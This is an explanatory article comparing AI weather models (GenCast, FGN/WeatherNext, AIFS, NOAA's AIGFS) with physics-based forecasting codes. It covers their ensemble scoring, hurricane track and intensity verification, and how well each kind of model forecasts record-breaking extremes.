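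GenCast needs more computation than GraphCast because it runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one TPU, and a centre with enough chips can make all 50 forecasts at once. Price and Willson (2024) report in DeepMind's announcement, *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions with state-of-the-art accuracy*, that ENS takes hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors.

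### Grading a whole ensemble

RMSE works on one number at a time, so grading an ensemble needs another measure. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

If an ensemble's two members forecast 10 and 14 degrees and the measured temperature is 11, their errors are 1 and 3 degrees, which average 2. The distances between members, counting every pairing in both orders and each member with itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which also average 2. The score is the average error minus half the average distance, or 2 − 1 = 1.

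An ensemble with both members at 14 has no spread to subtract, so it scores its full error, 3. Members at 2 and 20 score 4.5, although their mean is exactly right. The score therefore penalizes both confident mistakes and vague forecasts, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by giving the true probabilities. Blurring has no advantage here, because 50 copies of an average have no spread to subtract.

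On 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. For lead times beyond 36 hours, the published paper gives 99.6%, while the earlier preprint and DeepMind's announcement give 99.8%. The largest gains, between 10% and 30%, were often for surface weather and at lead times up to three to five days. Price and colleagues point out that the targets aren't independent, since a model that forecasts Tuesday's temperature well will usually do well on Tuesday night's too.

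GenCast's lead is smaller on other measures. It had a significantly lower RMSE than ENS for the ensemble mean on 78% of targets. Both means average 50 forecasts, so this comparison removes the advantage of blurring. The position of tropical cyclones in GenCast's average forecast was about 12 hours more accurate than in that of ENS, from one to four days ahead. In both ensembles, the spread roughly matched the size of the errors, which users need in order to trust a stated probability.

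The team also built a version of GenCast without diffusion, which used the same kind of network to make one forecast from each of many slightly altered starting states. It matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets, but its forecasts were blurred and too similar to one another. An ensemble made from GraphCast in the same way beat ENS on only 27% of targets, according to the preprint. Much of GenCast's success therefore depends on how it represents uncertainty, and a model that makes good single forecasts doesn't automatically make a good ensemble.

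ENS had one small advantage in the test because its starting state included up to two extra hours of observations. Its grid spacing of 0.2 degrees in 2019 was a handicap, but ECMWF halved the spacing in mid-2023.

### A faster successor

DeepMind's next ensemble model, FGN (for functional generative networks), which Google offers as WeatherNext 2, makes each forecast step in a single pass instead of removing noise repeatedly. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. They feed 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network, which slightly changes how the whole network behaves, much as ECMWF varies the settings of its parameterisations to make ENS. Each new set of numbers gives a different forecast. They also trained four separate copies of the network, with about 180 million parameters each, to reflect uncertainty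 about the model itself. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast, although FGN is larger and takes steps of six hours instead of 12.

FGN's training loss is a version of the CRPS that corrects for small ensembles by leaving out each member's distance to itself. For the members 10 and 14, the average distance between members is then 4 instead of 2, and subtracting half of that distance gives a score of 2 − 2 = 0. FGN was trained with two members, for which the score is zero whenever the outcome falls between them. The network can't rely on always putting one member very low and the other very high, because each member comes from its own random numbers. About half the time, both would land on the same side, far from the outcome.

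On 2023 weather, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5% and a maximum of 18%. Its average cyclone tracks for three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's from forecasts made a day later, though part of that gain comes from FGN's shorter time steps, which help the program that finds the cyclones.

The loss scores each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward getting regional patterns right. A separate model for every town could satisfy it, but their combined forecasts would make a nonsensical map. Yet FGN also beat GenCast on averages over whole regions. Alet and colleagues speculate that this is because 32 numbers have to account for all the variation in some 87 million output values, and the easiest way to do that is to vary the weather coherently. The model has flaws, including faint honeycomb patterns that follow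 its mesh in some humidity maps. One of the four trained copies also produced unstable forecasts in checks on 2022 weather, and the team replaced it before the final test.

### What a test on past weather cannot show

GraphCast and GenCast started their test forecasts from ERA5, which forecasters don't have in real time. Alet and colleagues have mostly answered this concern. They started FGN and a retrained GenCast from the analyses that ECMWF used on the day, and report that GenCast's lead over ENS persisted in 2023.

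A harder problem is that the ERA5 record is itself partly the output of a physics-based code, so a network that has learned ERA5's biases will score better for reproducing them. Scoring the forecasts against thermometers and rain gauges might give different results. The DeepMind teams left rain out of their main results because they did not trust the record of it, though rain is a large part of what people want from a forecast.

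Each main result also comes from a single year soon after the training data ends. One year contains few record-breaking events, so average scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle them. Lam and colleagues found that a GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021, but that adding the years up to 2020 made it better. They suspect the added years let it learn recent weather trends. Retraining every year is an easy fix, but the result suggests that some of the skill depends on the climate of the training period, and a test on the following year can't measure how much.

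Finally, the developers ran these tests on weather that had already happened. Alet and colleagues froze FGN's design before they scored it on 2023 weather, which is good practice, but outsiders have to take such claims on trust. That trust isn't needed when a weather centre publishes a forecast before the weather happens.

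## Did the advantage hold in daily forecasting and in hurricane seasons?

ECMWF has published live forecasts from its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), since October 2023, when it began running the model four times a day as a trial. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), a single forecast, AIFS Single, joined the centre's regular service on 25 February 2025. An ensemble of 51 forecasts, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July and runs "side by side" with the physics-based code (ECMWF, 2025).

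### AIFS beside the physics-based code

ECMWF trains AIFS in two stages, according to slides from GEWEX (2026), an international project on the world's water and energy cycles. The network learns first from ERA5, as GraphCast did, and then from operational data, because live forecasts start from the current analysis rather than ERA5. AIFS Single minimises squared error, so its forecasts blur further ahead, as GraphCast's do. AIFS ENS uses a probabilistic training objective instead.

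The learned system, AIFS Single, uses a much coarser grid than the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF (2025) lists a grid spacing of 36 kilometres and 13 levels for AIFS Single, against 9 kilometres and 137 levels for the ensemble, which therefore has about 170 times as many grid points. The first version of AIFS Single also had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected with version 1.1 in August 2025.

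The current version, AIFS v2, went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as Cycle 50r1 of the IFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, explains that the new version adds ocean waves, more land-surface quantities and more levels in the stratosphere. ECMWF reports that AIFS Single v2 forecasts waves substantially better than Cycle 50r1 in the medium range, and that it also forecasts snow cover better. These are the developers' own scores, for two quantities that AIFS had not forecast before.

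Comparing the new AIFS with the old one was difficult because the analysis changed on the same day as the model. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* compared the two versions' forecasts of temperature near the ground from January to March 2026. When each version was scored against the analysis it had started from, version 2 had larger errors than version 1.1 in places. The result was more favourable to version 2 when both versions were started from the new analysis and scored against it. So at least some of the apparent loss came from the change in the analysis used for scoring.

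AIFS has not replaced the IFS. ECMWF starts both from the same physics-based analysis. It plans another IFS upgrade for the second quarter of 2027 and a further one after its next supercomputer arrives (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF notes that in May 2026 it stopped experimental runs of outside learned models, including FourCastNet and GraphCast.

### The American models

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the country's weather service, launched three global forecasting systems on 17 December 2025. The first, AIGFS, makes a single forecast. Its developers, Wang, Cui and colleagues, made it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025), they call it an emulator of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's main physics-based model. It uses up to 99.7% less computing than the GFS, according to ForecastWatch's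 *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), and has smaller cyclone track errors at longer lead times.

AIGEFS, the second system, is an ensemble of 31 forecasts that needs 9% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA's claims about its accuracy are hard to reconcile. NOAA describes its skill as "comparable" to the physics-based ensemble's in the text carried by WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. But in the version carried by insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA says early results show that AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

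The third system, HGEFS, combines the learned ensemble with the older, physics-based one. In initial tests it consistently beat either ensemble alone, so NOAA has a practical reason to keep running the physics-based one.

### How the hurricane centre keeps score

Hurricanes are a harder live test, and someone other than the developers publishes the scores. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its highest sustained wind up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

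The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC used AI-based models in live operations. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored the models only on forecast times that all of them covered. It also took into account whether a run was ready in time. A GFS run that starts from noon data finishes at about 4 pm, an hour after the NHC publishes its noon forecast. Forecasters therefore take an earlier run and shift it to match the storm's observed position at noon, and the report scores the shifted version.

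Some seasons are easier than others, so the NHC also measures skill against a statistical formula based on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms:

skill (%) = 100 × (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error

For Atlantic storms in 2025, the formula's average five-day error was 428.8 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The official forecast's error was 168.5 nautical miles, 61% smaller than the formula's, while the GFS's was 362.3, only 16% smaller.

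The table gives average Atlantic errors for 2025 from Cangialosi and colleagues, with track in nautical miles and wind in knots. HFAI is a regional physics-based code for hurricanes. HCCA is a consensus, a combination of several models that the NHC weights by past performance and corrects for their usual biases.

| Forecast | Track, 2 days | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
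|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| GFS | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| European (ECMWF) | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| HFAI | 71.9 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| HCCA consensus | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Official NHC | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Statistical formula | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

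### The 2025 season

DeepMind's track errors two and three days ahead were more than a third smaller than the European model's. They were also smaller than those of the official forecast, which people make using many models. At five days, DeepMind's and the European model's errors were nearly equal, and those of the official forecast and the consensus were smaller.

Early press coverage made DeepMind's advantage look more dramatic. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reported a preliminary calculation by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, with five-day errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. The final figures, 173 and 362, are close to his. But his comparison left out the European model, and the GFS had a terrible year. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October, the GFS's average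 five-day error was over 500 miles, according to a meteorologist quoted by Gizmodo, because it kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never happened.

Melissa could have that much influence because the sample is small. The five-day column uses 59 forecasts made six hours apart, which cover less than 15 days of starting times. The comparison also excludes the first two Atlantic storms because DeepMind's model wasn't available for them.

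The learned model's lead lasted longer in the eastern Pacific. Across 49 forecasts, DeepMind's five-day track error there was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast, 136.1 for the European model and 159.1 for the GFS.

The European model is a weak benchmark for wind speed, because its two-day errors in the Atlantic were larger than the statistical formula's. Compared with HFAI, DeepMind was about 20% better at two days and level at five. In the eastern Pacific, HFAI was clearly better at five days, with an average error of 12.0 knots to DeepMind's 16.7.

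ECMWF's AIFS forecast storm tracks more accurately that season than the physics-based European model and even the official forecast, but it had essentially no skill in forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency in learned models to make storms too weak. Being a neural network therefore doesn't fully explain why DeepMind's model forecast winds better.

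### The claim of an extra day

The training data probably explains part of this. DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, uses the FGN design and trains simultaneously on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and an expert-curated database of nearly 5,000 historical storms. The storm records let the network train directly on wind speeds that a coarse global grid smooths out.

In August 2026 DeepMind and its partners published a test of this model in *Nature*. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the team ran the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024 and compared its forecasts with those of other leading models, including ECMWF's ensemble for track and a regional hurricane code for intensity. On average it gained more than 24 hours of lead time for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day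 forecasts, which DeepMind equates with a decade of progress at the rate of the past 20 years.

The NHC's figures allow a rough check of the claim on live forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's three-day track error (66.5 nautical miles) almost matched the European model's two-day error (65.2), a gain of about one day. Interpolating between the published lead times gives a gain of about 15 hours at four days and almost none at five. In the eastern Pacific, the same method gives a gain of roughly a day and a half at three to five days. The extra day is therefore a fair average, but the gain varies widely by ocean and lead time.

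Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the NHC report with two colleagues, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. This is a reason for some caution, but the scores are simple distances, and McNoldy, who isn't a co-author, had already reached similar figures for DeepMind and the GFS.

WeatherNext Cyclones performs well using data on a 28-kilometre grid, which DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than what traditional models use. A smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also performs well. This surprised the scientists involved, because specialists had thought that good intensity forecasts depended mainly on fine grids. DeepMind says nobody yet fully understands how its models make good intensity forecasts without them.

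### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

Partial results for 2026 again favour DeepMind's model. Up to 6 September, its average track error was lower than that of the official forecast and every other publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The data came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the *Nature* paper.

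Most of the year's evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of which became hurricanes, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane. Three days earlier, the European model and the GFS had placed its landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, hundreds of kilometres to the west. DeepMind's model had pointed to Florida from the first advisory, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), and the NHC followed DeepMind's model. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the centre forecast a Category 2 hurricane before the storm had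 a name, while many physics-based models forecast a weaker storm on a different track.

This was a useful forecast for people in Florida, but it is weak evidence about which kind of model is better. Successive forecasts of Isaias all depended on much the same steering winds, so a model that got those right early would keep being right. The run of good forecasts therefore counts as roughly one success, and two equally good models would each win on about half of all storms. Isaias also received a lot of attention because it hit the United States. DeepMind did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, according to the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, but far fewer people heard about that. The NHC's verification of the whole season will give a fuller answer; the NHC published its 2025 report at the end of March.

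### Sudden changes and blended forecasts

Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions of track or intensity from one run to the next (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). He was speaking of models in general, not only learned ones. A small change in the starting state can send a simulated storm to the other side of a weather system, and officials deciding on evacuations need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts changed less between cycles than those of the GFS, the European model or the HCCA consensus.

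Learned models may be more consistent between runs. Brennan gave this as one reason for relying on DeepMind during Isaias. But Cangialosi and colleagues didn't include DeepMind in their three-year comparison of consistency, so for now the evidence is mainly forecasters' experience.

The usual remedy for an unreliable model is to blend it with others. The reason this works is partly arithmetic. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have the same typical error *e*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always make the same mistake and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The typical error of their average is

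*e* × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If *e* is 100 nautical miles, the average has an error of 71 nautical miles when the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated and 87 when their correlation ρ is 0.5. If the two forecasts always have the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. A learned model can therefore improve a blend without being more accurate than the other members, if its errors differ from theirs.

The accuracy of a consensus forecast depends heavily on which models it includes and how it weights them. HCCA had the smallest five-day track error in the Atlantic in 2025, but the error of TVCA, another of the NHC's consensus forecasts, was 189.7 nautical miles, larger than the European model's. The NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026. Its specialists also decide which models to trust for each storm, using aircraft and satellite observations of the storm's structure,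 and some remain uneasy about learned forecasts that they can't explain.

The NHC's reliance on DeepMind makes later comparisons harder to interpret, because the official forecast is no longer independent of DeepMind's. For Isaias, the comparison partly shows how much people could improve on the learned model's forecast. The improvement was large for intensity, where Brennan said the official forecast was 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's.

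## Where do physics-based weather codes still forecast better?

The best evidence for physics-based codes comes from record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned model that makes a single forecast. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time.

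### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 values for 1979 to 2017, the period on which the learned models had trained, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted any value beyond those limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. For example, if a cell's hottest October reading in those 39 years was 26 degrees, a reading of 27 in October 2020 is a heat record, even if the cell reaches 35 every July. The test therefore includes harmless warm spells as well as dangerous heatwaves.

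The team counted records over land outside Antarctica at midnight and noon universal time. For 2020 it found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were about five heat records for every cold one, as one would expect in a warming climate. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a heatwave that breaks the record in 500 cells at noon on three days adds 1,500 to the total. The number of separate weather events is therefore much smaller.

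HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, in every season and in most climate zones. HRES had this advantage even though it started from less recent observations than the learned models.

The learned models consistently forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. A model that could never forecast above the old record would be wrong by five degrees when the record fell by five, and Zhang and colleagues describe a soft version of such a cap. HRES also underestimated large heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

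They think the learned models fail because the models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas the equations in HRES still hold at temperatures that nobody has recorded. That is plausible, but blurring could also explain the bias. Training the three learned models to minimize average error blurs their forecasts. A blurred forecast will fall short of most extremes, and by more when the extreme is larger, even if the network can extrapolate well.

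### The choice of score

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred also rewards forecasters for predicting extremes all the time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a town's record is 30 degrees, and in a certain weather pattern the temperature reaches 34 on ten days out of 100 and 28 on the rest. One forecaster always predicts the average, 28.6, and another always predicts 34. On the ten record days, the second forecaster is exactly right and the first is wrong by 5.4 degrees. Over all 100 days, the first has an RMSE of 1.8 degrees and the second 5.7.

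Zhang and colleagues knew about this and ran other checks. They compared how many records each model correctly forecast with how many of its record forecasts were false alarms. HRES did better than GraphCast at every lead time they report. HRES also did better when they scored only the cases in which both models had forecast a record.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged HRES less favourably in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhongwei Zhang, one of the four authors, also led the record study. They scored 2022 forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, using Aurora, a newer learned model, and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather built for live forecasting. The table gives the percentage of actual records that each model missed and the percentage of its record forecasts that were false alarms, combined across lead times of one to ten days.

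| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 65 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 70 | 37 | 91 | 68 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 94 | 43 | 96 | 76 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 65 | 22 | 90 | 36 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind, but it forecast heat records about one and a half times as often as they occurred, while the learned models forecast them too rarely. Which is better depends on whether missed records or false alarms do more harm. A health service that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave would do better with HRES. A power company that pays heavily for each false alarm might prefer Aurora. For wind, HRES missed fewer records than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and a smaller share of its record forecasts were wrong, but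 it gave more false alarms in total because it forecast wind records several times as often as either model.

HRES generally had the lowest squared error when only observed records were scored. But when Biegert and colleagues used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did much worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size.

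They also tried a score that first converts each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the relation between that model's forecasts and the outcomes. The score therefore doesn't penalize a model for forecasting too many or too few records, and measures only the information in its forecasts. HRES no longer consistently scored best. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same method to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models' forecasts were generally more informative. Biegert and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested had roughly the same information about records and differed mainly in how often they forecast one.

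Some of HRES's advantage on records therefore comes from forecasting a single possible course of the weather. But a user who gets only one number from each model can't turn it into a calibrated probability without extra work, so the misses in the table still matter in practice.

### The newest ensembles on record heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that newer learned ensembles forecast record heat better than physics-based models do. The record study had tested single forecasts from older models, and Zhang and colleagues expected the newer ensembles to have similar trouble because they train on the same ERA5 data.

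The comparison covered ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS), the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, which uses the FGN design. All three started from ECMWF's operational analyses in 2022. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 30% chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than ENS's, and GenCast's was 21% lower.

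The physics-based ensemble, ENS, was also too cool. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its record, all the ENS forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead were too low, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual temperature.

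Weather services don't usually issue raw ensemble forecasts, so the team also corrected ENS with a statistical formula fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ENS missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as the learned ensembles. But it forecast too many records, and its Brier score was only 14% lower than the raw ensemble's. Much of the learned models' lead over raw ENS therefore came from biases in ENS that forecasters already know how to reduce, though the learned models stayed ahead after the correction.

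The result depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and ENS had a better Brier score for records at midnight universal time. For 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ENS when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis. The models had learned the peculiarities of their own training data.

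The team also tested the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again scored better than ENS, but by smaller margins. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than that of ENS three days ahead and 19% lower at three and a half days, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% lower at the same lead times. Every model missed many more of these records. Half of them were higher than every learned forecast, compared with 62% to 63% that were higher than every ENS forecast.

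This is fairly strong evidence that, for heat, today's learned ensembles are at no disadvantage in practice, but it covers only one variable in one year. ECMWF has since given ENS a finer grid, so the current ensemble might do better. DeepMind's developers also checked their trained copies of FGN on 2022 weather, so the year wasn't completely new to them. Wessel and colleagues note that their results don't rule out limits on how far the models can extrapolate, and they leave open whether learned models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

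### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly by removing the extremes from FourCastNet's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data has no example of it.

Sun and colleagues trained separate versions of the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained some on all the data, some without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (the three strongest classes), and others without such storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

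The network that had never trained on a strong cyclone could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Thousands of examples of weaker storms didn't teach it how a storm grows beyond Category 2. This failure did not show in its average scores, because all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall. However, Sun and colleagues report that the networks showed promise in transferring what they learned from strong storms in one region to another.

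This transfer makes the limit less severe, because an event that is new to one place may have happened elsewhere. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that a model can forecast a new local event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. Transfer can't help with a storm stronger than any in the record for any region.

The evidence so far that learned models can't extrapolate to stronger storms comes from FourCastNet, an older design than the models that beat ENS on heat. FourCastNet was less accurate than physics-based codes even on ordinary weather, so a better network might extrapolate further. Wessel and colleagues recommend the same kind of experiment, removing extremes and retraining the models, to find out how far forecasts depend on similar events in training.

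The other reply is that developers can add the missing extremes to the training data. Physics-based codes can simulate as many strong storms as computing time allows, and Zhang and colleagues suggest training on them. They point out that FourCastNet did much better on strong cyclones when its training data included some. Those storms came from ERA5, though, so the experiment did not test whether simulated storms are good enough.

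Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, describe a way to make such storms from ordinary ones. The method calculates gradients through a weather model, as in training a neural network, but uses them to adjust the starting weather instead of the model. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes that would give it the outcome of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data as a possible use. A learned model trained on such storms could inherit any errors in the model that produced them.

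Developers have tried using simulated data more narrowly, to correct finished forecasts. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a network trained on detailed simulations of western Pacific cyclones, at 3-kilometre grid spacing, to add the missing inner structure to FuXi's coarse storms. The network strengthened the winds in two 2024 storms from outside that region, Tropical Storm John in the eastern Pacific and Hurricane Milton in the North Atlantic. Two storms are too few to show that the method is reliable.

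### Cyclone winds and single events

Studies of cyclones generally find that learned models forecast a storm's position well but underestimate its intensity. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), Mark DeMaria, James Franklin and colleagues found that the learned models they tested produced competitive tracks but substantially underestimated intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues repeated the comparison for newer ensembles, using 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength.

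For storms in 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ENS did in about 90% of the 41 cases that could be scored, and GenCast did so in 78%. Both made the strongest winds too weak, while ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Some of ENS's advantage may come from the choice of reference, which was ECMWF's analysis, because the same physics-based code helps to produce it. But the learned models' storms are also likely too weak because both networks trained on ERA5, where cyclones are weaker still, before their final training on operational analyses. These newer ensembles forecast position better than older learned models but keep much of the error in wind speed.

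Chalumeau and colleagues also mention an opposite result for storm tracks. In TCBench, another benchmark published this year, NOAA's physics-based ensemble had better probabilistic track scores than the learned ensembles tested. The two studies used different models, seasons and scores, so neither refutes the other. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall for 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

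Studies of single events disagree even more. Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues found that learned models underestimated the strongest winds in Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in 2023. Olivier Pasche and colleagues examined several recent disasters, and according to Biegert and colleagues, the results of such case studies depend on the event. The studies disagree partly because some examine more extreme weather than others. Leonardo Olivetti and Gabriele Messori found that learned models did slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Values that extreme are common in 39 years of training data, so learned models could still struggle with record-breaking weather.

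Researchers also choose their own cases, and a few well-chosen storms can make either kind of model look better. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) tries to fix this with a shared set of case studies for several kinds of dangerous weather, on which anyone can test any model. A fixed list prevents selective reporting but doesn't enlarge the sample of rare events.

### Do learned models follow the physics?

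Massimo Bonavita and others have found that learned models fail to reproduce the statistics of small-scale weather, and blurring is one cause. A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reasons, and a model that ignores physics might fail without warning in new conditions.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether the newer ensembles reproduce the link seen in real cyclones between lower central pressure and stronger winds. They ranked the simulated storms by pressure and by wind and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which would be −1 if lower pressure always came with stronger wind. The simulated storms were too weak, but the correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. FGN reproduced this link although its training loss never directly rewards it.

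Researchers can also test a model by disturbing its atmosphere, for example by adding a patch of low pressure to calm conditions, and checking whether the disturbance develops as theory predicts. Gregory Hakim, who also worked on the altered hurricanes, and Sanjit Masanam ran such tests on a learned model, and the responses looked realistic. A model that had only memorised sequences of weather maps would have no obvious reason to respond properly to an artificial disturbance.

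Tobias Selz and George Craig found a clear failure in a learned model when they made the disturbances extremely small. In the atmosphere, tiny errors begin in small eddies, which change much faster than large weather systems, so each halving of the starting error gains less forecast time than the one before. If the gains were two days, then one day, then half a day, and so on, they could never total more than four days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors instead doubled every two days whatever their size, each halving would gain two more days, and better instruments could extend forecasts without limit.

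Physics-based codes reproduce this faster growth of smaller errors, but the learned models that Selz and Craig tested don't. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report the same failure in models of very different design, including GenCast, and in their own networks. The newer ensembles have not fixed this problem. For larger starting errors, the learned and physics-based models behave alike, which may be why Hakim and Masanam's larger disturbances produced realistic weather.

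Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to the training data, which leaves out the smallest and fastest processes. They tested this by training 12 identical networks on different parts of the output of Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. A network that received all the variables at the finest time step did show the effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

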